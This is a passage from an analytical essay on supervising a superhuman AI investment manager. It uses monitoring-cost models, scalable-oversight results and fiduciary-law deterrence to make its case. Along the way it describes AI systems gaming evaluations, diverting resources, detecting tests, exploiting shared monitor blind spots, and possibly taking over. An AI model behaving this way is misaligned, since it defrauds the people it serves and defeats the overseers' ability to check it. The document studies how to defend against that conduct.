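Some theorists have since tried to meet that burden. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures a "capability trap", a range of ability in which a more capable AI leaves its principal worse off. In its model, the agent divides its effort between real work and manipulating the evaluation. As the agent's ability grows, manipulation may become more rewarding than work, even though the agent's aims have not changed. The trap appears only if the principal fails to improve the evaluation, and the paper does not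 prove that the trap exists. But it describes a way Hanson's child could do worse with a more capable adviser.

### Ordinary rents over fifty years

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it did not. He expected AI agents to earn ordinary-sized rents, which would accumulate until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. People might lose control in this way even if they became richer.

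The arithmetic of a family trust shows how this could happen. If a manager secretly costs the trust 1 percent of its value each year, the share of the faithful manager's result that remains after 50 years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or 60.5 percent. If a faithful manager would have earned 5 percent a year, the $10 million would have grown to about $115 million, but the beneficiary's family has only $69 million. If the operator took the missing money and invested it equally well, it now owns the other $45 million or so. At a tracking error of 5 percent, the family would probably not have noticed from the returns, since an even chance of detecting a 1 percent loss takes 96 years.

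The family may still have been right to hire the manager. If the manager's investments beat the index by 2 percent a year before the hidden loss, the family would finish with about 63 percent more than with the index fund. The example supports both Hanson's expectation that the owner gains from an abler agent and Christiano's worry about who ends up with the wealth. Under present law, the money the family lost would belong to the operator, because an AI cannot own property. An operator that took 1 percent a year from thousands of trusts would become very powerful without taking an unusual amount from any of them.

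By November 2026 Christiano was worried about a much faster scenario, an AI takeover. By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports his view that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, and put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent.

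Christiano's views on supervision are more useful than those forecasts for deciding how much a trustee should spend on monitoring, because no contract or audit would be worth much after a takeover. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better graders, the systems that score an AI's work during training, will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour.

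Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and said the real difference in intelligence could be much greater (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Hanson's comparison uses a twelve-year-old, who could read a bank statement. How much an owner can verify with checks of that kind, and what other checks cost, matters more to a trustee than which comparison is better.

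### A toy model of monitoring

A simple model with invented figures shows how the best amount of monitoring changes as the gap widens. Let L be the amount the trust would lose each year if nobody checked the manager, and let m be the yearly spending on checks. Suppose that every $5,000 review finds and stops the same fraction of whatever loss remains. The loss then falls exponentially as spending rises, and the owner chooses m to minimise

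m + L·exp(−m/k)

The difficulty of checking, k, is the number of dollars that must be spent on checking to reduce the loss to about 37 percent of what it was. As the capability gap widens, reviewers find less in each review, so k rises.

The owner should keep spending until the last dollar of checking saves exactly one dollar of loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives (L/k)·exp(−m/k) = 1, and therefore

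m = k·ln(L/k)

With this spending, the remaining loss is k. If k is at least L, even the first dollar of checking saves no more than a dollar, so the best spending is zero and all of L remains. The table assumes L is $100,000, or 1 percent of the family trust, and rounds to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Difficulty of checking, k | Share of the remaining loss that a $5,000 review stops | Best spending | Loss that remains | Total cost |
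|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 63 percent | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | 22 percent | $32,000 | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| $60,000 | 8 percent | $31,000 | $60,000 | $91,000 |
| $100,000 | 5 percent | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Spending on monitoring rises at first because harder checks cost more. It peaks at about $37,000, when k is also about $37,000, then falls to zero as checks stop being worth the cost. The remaining loss rises throughout, so a trustee cannot use the monitoring bill to judge how safe the trust is. For example, the bills in the two middle rows are almost the same, but the remaining loss is three times as large in one as in the other.

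The model treats all checking as equally difficult, which is too pessimistic. An auditor can confirm with the custodian that the trust owns its shares, however clever the manager is. Suppose $60,000 of the $100,000 at risk comes from things an auditor can verify, such as overcharged fees and poor trade prices, with k at $3,000. The other $40,000 comes from investment judgment, with k at $60,000. The trustee should spend about $9,000 on the verifiable part, which reduces that loss to $3,000, and nothing on checking the manager's judgment. Monitoring and remaining losses then total $52,000, compared with $91,000 when everything is as hard to check as judgment. The law requires a trustee to review an agent's work in any case, and the verifiable part is the sensible place to do it.

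Limits on the manager become more valuable as checking gets harder. In the model, reducing L by one dollar saves the owner k/L dollars, which is 20 cents when k is $20,000 and 60 cents when k is $60,000. Once the owner has stopped checking, the same reduction saves a full dollar. A trustee who can no longer afford useful reviews should therefore put more effort into the limits in the mandate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different trade-off, in which giving an agent wider powers lowers monitoring costs, because the principal reviews less, but raises the residual loss. This holds when the owner approves each action. A trustee who checks the portfolio afterwards can often reduce both with a narrower mandate, as in the earlier example.

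### Whether the manager is still worth hiring

The total cost in the model can never exceed L, because the owner can always stop checking and accept the loss. This supports Hanson's side of the argument, because if the loss at risk stays at $100,000 while the manager's gain over the index fund keeps growing, a more capable manager must eventually be the better choice.

For the family trust, the manager has to cover the extra $50,000 fee and the $10,000 for the operator's guarantees, as well as the costs in the model. The next table compares two guesses about how much a perfectly faithful manager would gain over the index fund at each level of difficulty. The gain grows quickly with ability in one guess and slowly in the other.

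| k | Costs to cover | Fast-growing gain | Left for the trust | Slow-growing gain | Left for the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | $112,000 | $150,000 | $38,000 | $120,000 | $8,000 |
| $60,000 | $151,000 | $250,000 | $99,000 | $140,000 | −$11,000 |
| $100,000 | $160,000 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $150,000 | −$10,000 |

When the manager's gain grows quickly with capability, Hanson is right and the trust does best with the most capable manager. The trust does best with the least capable of the four when the gain grows slowly, and it should then prefer the index fund to the two most capable. Monitoring costs are the same in both cases, so the best choice depends on whether the gain grows faster than those costs.

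The slow case is quite likely in investing, because rival investors may be using equally capable managers. As rivals improve, the manager's gain over the index shrinks. The loss at risk, L, might not shrink, because a manager can favour its operator at the client's expense without any advantage over the market. L might even grow, since a more capable manager may find more ways to benefit its operator.

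The trustee also has to estimate k, and a mistake matters more in deciding whether to hire the manager than in deciding how much to monitor. Suppose the trustee believes k is $20,000 when it is $60,000. The trustee spends $32,000 on monitoring, which is almost the right amount, but expects a hidden loss of $20,000 when the real one is about $58,000. If the manager's gain is $140,000, the trustee expects the trust to finish $28,000 ahead of the index fund, but it finishes about $11,000 behind.

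Market forces might limit the loss without any monitoring. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from their owners' work to an unauthorised task. As they divert more, useful AI work becomes scarcer and more profitable at the margin, which gives an agent that cares partly about profit a reason to return to it. This incentive weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, because the agent's reward from the unauthorised task is less exposed to that loss than the firm's profits. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with much more diversion than the other.

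Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the answers were guesses about the behaviour of systems like the models themselves. His result on verification is more relevant to an operator's budget. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. But a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. A trustee comparing operators might therefore ask how much each spends on verifying its AI manager's work relative to running it.

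### Why checking may stop too early

The toy model assumes that whoever pays for the checks also bears the loss, which isn't true of many trustees. Suppose a professional trustee pays for reviews out of a fixed fee and expects to bear only a quarter of any hidden loss, through damage to its reputation or a claim by the beneficiary. When k is $20,000, the trustee does best by spending about $4,500 instead of $32,000, and the trust loses $80,000 a year instead of $20,000. The trustee would stop checking entirely once k reached $25,000, well below the level at which the beneficiary would want it to stop.

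*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker and their employer. The worker may do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and check the result. In one version of the model, the chance of catching an error rises with effort along the same exponential curve as in the toy model. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Two workers with almost the same skill at checking may therefore behave completely differently. Some rational workers serve their employer worse once they have the AI, because they delegate too much and check too little. A better AI can make this worse, since rarer errors give workers less reason to check.

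Checking can also stop abruptly when a reviewer has to spend money before finding anything. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) includes a similar threshold in its model of AI effort, because reasoning models use some computation before their accuracy rises above zero. Suppose a reviewer of the family trust needs $10,000 a year to keep up with the manager's methods. If k is $58,000, checking is barely worthwhile, and the trustee should spend about $42,000, including the start-up cost. If k is $60,000, checking would save only about $9,400 before subtracting the start-up cost, so the trustee should spend nothing. This slight increase in difficulty raises the yearly loss from $58,000 to $100,000.

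Sreenivas and Larson study payment by results, which could replace some monitoring. The client in their model cannot see which AI model an agent uses or how hard it works, so the client pays it a share of the value of its output. The best share for the client is the square root of the smallest share that would get the agent to do any work. If that minimum is 4 percent, the client should offer 20 percent. The agent then delivers 80 percent of the best possible quality, and the client keeps 64 percent of the maximum value. They tested the model on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where quality can be measured immediately with an answer key. A trustee may wait years to find out how good an investment decision was, so a performance fee is a much weaker substitute for monitoring.

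Slow feedback is central to the account of checking in Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of doing a task with AI to keep falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the work depends on human time:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether a result is good. It is a fraction of a second when a programmer's code fails to run, and years for a venture capital investment. More experienced experts can shorten it by predicting the outcome, but they charge more. A reviewer with twice the experience who charges three times as much would raise the cost of verification by half. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease".

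They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer. Young analysts learn to judge investments by doing routine analysis, which firms are giving to AI. Experienced reviewers also produce notes and corrections that developers can use to train the next model. The capability gap could therefore widen from both sides, and k could rise even in a year when the trust's manager did not improve.

Their model predicts that firms will deploy AI they cannot afford to verify, but this prediction depends on human checking improving slowly. They stress that better tools for inspecting AI systems would slow the rise in costs. But investing involves long delays and expensive experts, so their argument applies more strongly there than in most fields.

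### Measured oversight across capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseen system's rating in a game exceeds the overseer's by D points, the overseer's chance of winning is

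1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about 1 game in 11. "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested pairs of models in four games in which one tried to oversee the other, and estimated how skill in each role rose with a model's general rating, which came from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The same gap in general rating produced different results in each game because general ability does not translate equally into every skill.

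| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|
| Debate: judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia: identify the disloyal player in a group | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code: detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames: keep an AI contained in a simulated crisis | 9.4 percent |

Debate's 51.7 percent looks by far the best, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. The estimates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

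These figures give a rough idea of k. If a $5,000 review of the family trust stopped 10 percent of the remaining loss, in line with the success rate in Backdoor Code, k would be about $47,000. The trustee should then spend about $35,000 a year on reviews and would still lose $47,000. If the rate fell to 5 percent, k would be about $97,000, and the trustee should spend only about $2,500 a year.

Reviewing a portfolio is not much like any of these games, though, and an auditor can demand records from a custodian, which no player could do. The models were also older and weaker than today's, and followed instructions to play their roles. Nobody knows how many rating points would separate a human reviewer from a superhuman investor. The most reliable finding is that the effect of capability depends heavily on the kind of task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but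 hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the overseen model more than the overseer.

Research on human reviewers is also discouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right. Neither of the simple aids they tested improved people's judgment overall. In one study, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched the answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

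Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people and an AI together had done better than either alone. They did better probably in part because the people knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The trustee of the family trust may still know more than the manager about the beneficiary's needs. But when the choice is between two bonds, a trustee who spends an afternoon reading about the one the manager prefers may only become more confident that the manager is right.

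### AI monitors

An AI monitor could make each review far cheaper. Suppose each run costs $50 and stops 10 percent of the remaining loss, as the $5,000 human review does. Then k falls from about $47,000 to about $475. The trustee would run the monitor about 50 times a year for $2,500, and the hidden loss would fall below $500. Monitoring and hidden loss together would cost about $3,000, compared with $83,000 under human review.

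That result depends on each run having a fresh chance of finding what the others missed, but runs of the same monitor tend to miss the same things. Suppose 30 percent of the loss is in a blind spot common to every run. However often the trustee runs the monitor, $30,000 a year will remain hidden. The combined cost is then about $33,000, still much lower than with human reviewers, so the monitor is well worth buying. The danger is that the trustee will treat a lack of findings as evidence that little loss remains. After 50 runs, the trustee may believe that the hidden loss is below $500 when it is more than sixty times as large. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates this kind of false confidence.

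The monitor's blind spot may also grow if the operator rewards the AI manager for passing the monitor's checks, because training will then tend to favour whatever the monitor does not detect. The trustee should therefore choose and pay for the monitor, and keep its results out of the manager's training.

A second monitor with different weaknesses would help more than extra runs of the first. If each missed 30 percent of the loss and their blind spots were unrelated, both would miss only 9 percent, and the hidden loss would fall from $30,000 to $9,000. Real blind spots will overlap more, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A monitor built on the same model as the manager is the worst choice. It may share the manager's mistakes about which investments are good, and if training gave that model a tendency to hold back, the monitor might not flag the result.

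Somebody also has to check the monitor. One proposal is a chain in which people check a modest AI, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the manager. Each step crosses a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. If three independent steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when overseers gain more from greater ability than the systems they oversee do. When the system being overseen has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best. Their calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but shared errors could make one failure lead to another.

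The trustee can measure part of a monitor's reliability without understanding how the monitor works. An auditor could take a copy of the trust's records, insert 50 known problems, such as inflated fees or trades at poor prices, and count how many the monitor reports. If it reports 45, the trustee can expect it to catch roughly 90 percent of similar problems, and can repeat the test whenever the developer updates the monitor. The test covers only problems that the auditor knows how to create, so it cannot measure how often the monitor would notice a worse investment chosen for reasons that neither the auditor nor the trustee could follow.

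## Enforcing the duties: detection, penalties and who can pay

Suppose an auditor discovers that the operator made $100,000 in a year at the family trust's expense. The manager kept finding underpriced shares, bought them for the operator's own account and gave the trust its next-best choices. The trustee has a duty to pursue the trust's claims, so would normally sue the operator. If the trustee had supervised the operator carelessly, the beneficiary could sue the trustee too.

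### What a court can order

Section 1001 of the Uniform Trust Code lists the remedies a court can order for a trustee's breach, and agency law gives the trustee broadly similar remedies against a disloyal operator.

| Remedy | What the court orders | How it might apply to the family trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for loss | The wrongdoer restores the trust to the value it would have had | The operator pays the $40,000 that the trust lost through poor trade prices |
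| Account of profits and disgorgement | The wrongdoer calculates its profit from the breach and hands it over | The operator pays the $20,000 that its bank earned on the trust's cash |
| Setting aside the deal | Each side returns what it received | The operator takes back its $400,000 of bonds and refunds the price |
| Reducing or denying pay | The wrongdoer loses some or all of its fee | The operator repays part of its $50,000 |
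| Removal | Someone else takes over | A new trustee replaces one who ignored the auditor's warnings |

A court can also order a trustee to perform a neglected duty or forbid a breach before it happens. Under section 1002, a trustee who commits a breach must pay for the trust's loss or hand over the trustee's own profit from the breach, whichever is greater.

Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, explains why the law needs both compensation and disgorgement. In his example, a trustee leases trust property to himself at too low a rent, which costs the trust $100. If the trustee gains $80, having to compensate the trust is enough to deter him. If he gains $120, he would still be $20 better off after compensating the trust, so the court has to take the whole gain to deter him.

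Economists often defend a breach of contract that creates more value than it destroys. Kelly rejects this reasoning for trusts, because the settlor has already chosen who should receive any gains from the property. A trustee who finds a more profitable use for it can disclose the opportunity and ask for approval, and disgorgement gives him a reason to do so.

### Why repaying the gain does not deter

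In 1968 the economist Gary Becker worked out how large a penalty must be to deter people who may never be caught. Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman applied similar reasoning to fiduciaries in 1991. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance that the fiduciary has to pay for it, and P the total payment. On average the breach earns G − pP, so the penalty deters it only if

P ≥ G / p

The table applies this to a hidden gain of $100,000.

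| Chance of having to pay, p | Penalty needed | Average profit if the operator only repays its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.3 | $333,000 | $70,000 |
| 0.05 | $2,000,000 | $95,000 |

Disgorgement alone therefore deters too little whenever p, the probability of detection, is below 1. Cooter and Freedman compared disgorgement to a law that only makes thieves who are caught return what they stole.

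The chance of having to pay depends on whether someone notices the breach, sues over it and proves it. If those chances are 30, 70 and 50 percent, the overall chance is about 10.5 percent and the penalty must be about $950,000. Kelly found no reliable data on how often trustees escape liability. He cites a study that put the average chance of detecting fraud at about 30 percent, and thinks the chance may be lower for breaches of trust. Some beneficiaries are reluctant to sue a trustee who decides how much money they receive, and the trustee's legal costs may come out of the trust. Breaches by a superhuman manager would be harder to notice and prove.

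Kelly would let courts multiply the award, so that fiduciaries pay the full harm or gain on average. American courts traditionally refused to award punitive damages for breach of trust, but many now allow them in egregious cases. The Supreme Court limited their size in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where it said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At that ratio, a beneficiary who had lost $100,000 could receive about $1 million in total, enough to deter the breach if p is at least 0.1. At p = 0.05, the punitive part would have to be 19 times the compensation. The Court has accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, but it has not said how much higher.

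An operator that is caught may also lose clients. Suppose it has 1,000 clients who each pay $50,000 a year, and a scandal would drive away a tenth of them for a year, costing it $5 million. Even a 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $250,000, which outweighs a gain of $100,000 from one trust. But an AI manager can take $100,000 from every client in the same way. The operator would then gain $100 million, while losing all its clients for a year would cost it only $50 million.

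Carelessness is often easier to deter than disloyalty, because it usually harms the trust more than it benefits the operator. If the operator skips $500 of research that would have added $10,000 to the trust, ordinary compensation deters it as long as the chance of detection is at least 5 percent. When the operator takes an investment that the trust should have had, its gain roughly equals the trust's loss, so compensation deters it only if detection is almost certain.

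### Shifting the burden of proof

The law can also raise p. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the facts and w the chance that a claim based on them succeeds, so that p = d × w. Cooter and Freedman saw the strict rules on conflicts of interest as a way to raise p, because presuming disloyalty raises w and so reduces the need for large penalties.

Suppose the operator overcharges the trust by $100,000 when selling it bonds, and an auditor has a 50% chance of linking the seller to the operator. If the beneficiary must then prove that the manager chose the bonds disloyally, w might be only 0.2. Then p is 0.1 and the necessary penalty is $1 million. Under the no-further-inquiry rule, w might be 0.95, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $211,000.

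Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel had some doubts about this account. They thought disgorgement made more sense as a way to push fiduciaries to bargain openly with their clients before acting.

Shifting the burden of proof does not help anyone discover a breach, so p can never exceed d. If the operator makes its gain by buying the best shares for itself and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the penalty must be $2 million even if the beneficiary is certain to win in court.

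Shifting the burden also stops helping if loyal operators cannot prove their loyalty. Let q₁ be the chance that a disloyal operator has to pay and q₀ the chance that a loyal one does. Loyalty only saves an operator the difference, so deterrence requires

(q₁ − q₀) × P ≥ G

If a disloyal operator has a 50 percent chance of paying and a loyal one never pays, a $200,000 penalty is enough to deter a $100,000 breach. If the loyal operator has a 40 percent chance of paying, the penalty must be $1 million. If both are equally likely to pay, no penalty gives an operator a reason to be loyal.

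That could happen if courts made operators prove that every investment was the best one for the beneficiary. Even an honest operator could not prove this if its manager were superhuman. Reversing the burden of proof works for conflicted deals because an honest operator can avoid them. It would also work for missing logs, since any operator can keep logs, and courts already tend to resolve doubts against trustees who kept poor records.

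### Operators that cannot pay or cannot see the fault

An AI that owns no assets can't lose money to a fine. Penalties can affect its conduct only through the people who train it, restrict it or switch it off, and those people work for the operator or the developer.

The operator may also have too little money to pay the penalty. If it has $500,000, a $2 million penalty deters it no more than a $500,000 one. The most it can lose is then five times a $100,000 gain, so it is deterred only if p is at least 0.2.

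Wrongdoers can avoid paying even after an investigation exposes them. Kelly describes the scandal at the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust founded in 1884 to educate Hawaiian children. Its trustees each received about $1 million a year. After a newspaper exposé and official investigations, a court removed them, and the state's attorney general prepared to sue them for nearly $200 million. The trustees settled using an insurance policy that the estate had paid for, and returned no money.

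The deterrence formula assumes that someone decides whether to commit the breach. If training gave the manager a bias that the operator doesn't know about, nobody made that decision, but a penalty can still influence how hard the operator looks for faults. Suppose the manager has a 10 percent chance of developing a harmful bias each year, and the operator expects to pay an average of $100,000 per client if it does. An audit that halved the risk would save the operator $5,000 per client each year, so it would be worth buying for $2,000. At that price, the operator would not buy an audit that prevented only one bias in 20, because it would save only $500.

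In the second case, the penalty doesn't make the manager safer. The operator adds about $10,000 a year to its fee to cover the risk, or leaves the market. The higher fee can still help the trustee, because it includes a cost the trustee wouldn't otherwise know about when comparing the manager with the index fund.

Penalties can also discourage an operator from looking for faults or admitting them. After an employee at AXA Rosenberg found the coding error, a senior official told staff to keep quiet about it. If the penalty is larger when an operator knew about a fault, the operator may prefer not to run tests that would reveal one.

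A regulator could charge operators only the clients' loss for faults they report promptly, and much more for faults that others discover. If the loss is $100,000 and there is a 5 percent chance that someone else will discover the fault, reporting it is cheaper on average only if the penalty for hiding it exceeds $2 million. The trustee could not easily write such a penalty into a contract, because courts generally refuse to enforce agreed penalties far above the likely loss.

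### Bonds, insurance and strict liability

Under a surety bond, another firm, the surety, promises to pay the client up to a fixed amount if the operator cannot, and can then recover the money from the operator. Legally required bonds have been small. Lightbourne (2017), in *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, reports that Alabama required an investment adviser to maintain either $10,000 or a $50,000 surety bond, while New York required no bond. Advisers registered with the SEC did not have to meet the state rules. A $50,000 bond would cover half of a $100,000 loss but only a fortieth of the penalty needed at p = 0.05.

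A trustee can ask for more security than the law requires. For example, the operator could leave each year's $50,000 fee with the custodian for five years. Once $250,000 had built up, the risk of losing it would deter a $100,000 breach if p was at least 0.4. The operator would probably charge more for waiting, as part of the cost of bonding.

Insurance can compensate the trust, but it may weaken deterrence because the insurer pays for the operator's mistakes. Charging risky operators higher premiums restores the deterrent, but the insurer then has to judge the manager, which is as hard for its experts as for the trustee's. Unlike the trustee, the insurer sees claims against many operators, so it may notice that one model causes more of them. But if many operators use the same model, one fault could produce claims against all of them at once, so the insurer might limit its cover.

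Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it was careful. In American product liability, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), courts usually do not consider how careful the manufacturer was. Anyone harmed by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings may claim against any firm in the supply chain. A beneficiary would therefore not have to prove what careful development of a superhuman investor involves. However, American courts generally do not let people use product liability to recover purely financial losses, which are the only losses a bad trade causes.

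Strict liability for every investment loss would also defeat the purpose of hiring the manager, because the operator would keep the portfolio in cash or something nearly as safe. Strict liability suits events that anyone can identify, such as a trade in a banned asset or a deposit with the operator's affiliate. The trustee can add it to the contract by having the operator agree to repay any loss from a trade outside the mandate, whatever caused the trade.

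The NYU Journal of Law & Business describes a 2023 American bill that would have made anyone deploying AI strictly liable for harm it caused, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Because of that exception, courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care, which is the hardest question for them to answer about a superhuman manager.

### Whose knowledge counts when a machine acts

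The largest penalties often depend on someone's state of mind, so when an AI chose the trade, the court has to decide whose state of mind to examine. Kelly explains that courts are most likely to award punitive damages against a trustee who acted maliciously, in bad faith, fraudulently, or in a particularly reckless or self-serving way. Many securities fraud claims require scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness.

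Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set that rate as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

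The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until it made the trades. The program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected his choices. He had not written it to exploit anyone's mistake, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that a fundamental mistake had occurred.

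The majority's approach, which looks only at what the programmers knew, suits a program whose rules a person wrote. But nobody writes a superhuman manager's reason for buying a particular share, so a court using that approach would nearly always find the programmers innocent. Lord Mance's test would work better for trades that look wrong to an ordinary professional, but neither test would help much with a disloyal trade that looks like good investing.

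In another dispute, the client avoided the question of what knowledge to attribute to an AI by focusing on what the manager had said about it. The Hong Kong investor Samathur Li let the investment firm Tyndaris manage $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed, with an AI system called K1, which used news and social media to predict the stock market. In February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million in a single day. Tyndaris sued Li's company in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and the company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. The suit produced no ruling on who is responsible for an AI's trades. But the counterclaim shows the value of getting an operator's promises in writing, because a court can compare them with the facts without understanding the AI.

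Lawyers were still debating the issue in 2026. Hall (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and securities law* that securities law relies on attributing conduct to people and assessing their intent and control, so it does not fit an AI that plans and acts for long periods without human direction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he discusses an attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, and asks what could replace scienter if a financial crime had no person behind it. He wants Congress to act promptly. According to his firm, Davis Polk (2026), he expects the important question to become who put the system on the market.

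Gervais and Nay think existing law is adequate. As Jones Walker summarises their argument, courts have always inferred intent from conduct, without needing to look inside a defendant's mind, and they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Under this approach, a court could infer disloyalty if the manager repeatedly bought shares for the operator just before the trust's orders raised their price. The inference is much harder if the manager only does less for the trust than it could.

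Fiduciary law sometimes removes the need to prove intent. Lightbourne notes that a federal appeals court understood the Supreme Court to have removed the need to prove scienter under an adviser's federal fiduciary duty, though it held that the statute does not cover every breach of trust. Clients generally cannot sue for damages under that statute, so they depend on the SEC to enforce it. Under trust and agency law, a beneficiary or trustee can recover the profit from a conflicted deal without proving that anyone meant harm, but may still need to prove bad intent to recover the larger sum that would have deterred the deal.

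### Field evidence on human fiduciaries

Economists have tested whether fiduciary duties change behaviour, mostly by studying annuities, contracts that turn savings into retirement income. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, examined variable annuities, in which the customer's money goes into investment funds. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive contracts, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard in 2016, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent.

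A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so much of this change probably came from firms preparing for liability they never fully faced. Other market changes after 2016 could also have contributed.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares brokers' annuity sales in states whose courts treat brokers as fiduciaries with sales in states whose courts do not. Its comparison group is brokers who are also registered as investment advisers, because they owe a federal fiduciary duty in every state. The paper covers 22,472 contracts that one large company sold between 2013 and 2015 in counties along the borders between the two kinds of state. It measures how much other brokers' sales differed across each border and subtracts the difference for the comparison group, which removes the effect of local conditions that influenced both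 groups equally.

Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold contracts whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher than those sold by brokers without one. The standard error was 0.11 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 0.47 points. At 0.25 points, a $10 million investment would earn an extra $25,000 a year. The duty also reduced the number of broker firms in a county by about 16 percent.

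Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to test whether the number of firms fell only because the duty raised the general cost of doing business, or also because it raised the cost of giving bad advice. They found evidence of both effects. Most of the firms that left did so because of the general costs, while firms that faced only a higher cost for bad advice usually improved their advice. In simulations, a stricter duty improved advice further but drove out more firms. An AI operator might likewise reduce its conflicts of interest or refuse clients in states with strict duties.

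The prudent investor rule, which states adopted at different times, offers evidence about the duty of care. It replaced older law that had discouraged trustees from buying stock. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2010), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation*, used federal banking data from 1986 to 1997 and found that institutional trustees held 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more stock after the reform. This accounted for roughly 10 to 30 percent of the total rise in their stockholdings over the period.

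Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, later examined whether trustees had simply taken more risk with everyone's money. They found no increase in stockholdings at the quarter of banks with the smallest average trust accounts, whose beneficiaries could probably least afford losses. They also found signs that trustees were rebalancing portfolios more often as share prices rose. Trustees therefore seem to have responded to the rule's requirement to match risk to the trust, as well as its permission to buy shares.

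These studies are good evidence that fiduciary law changes what human professionals and their firms do. An AI operator is also a firm with managers, lawyers and money to lose, so it would probably respond to rules about commissions and affiliated products. The studies are much weaker evidence that the law would reduce a bias the operator can't find, because no one at the firm could decide to stop it.

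They also depend on outcomes that outsiders could measure. Bhattacharya and colleagues could value an annuity from its terms and the past returns of its funds, and bank reports showed how much stock trustees held. Nobody can yet calculate how much a superhuman manager should have earned. Human fiduciaries also worked under courts and regulators that had some ability to detect and punish disloyalty. Armstrong did not think people could count on having that ability with very capable AIs.
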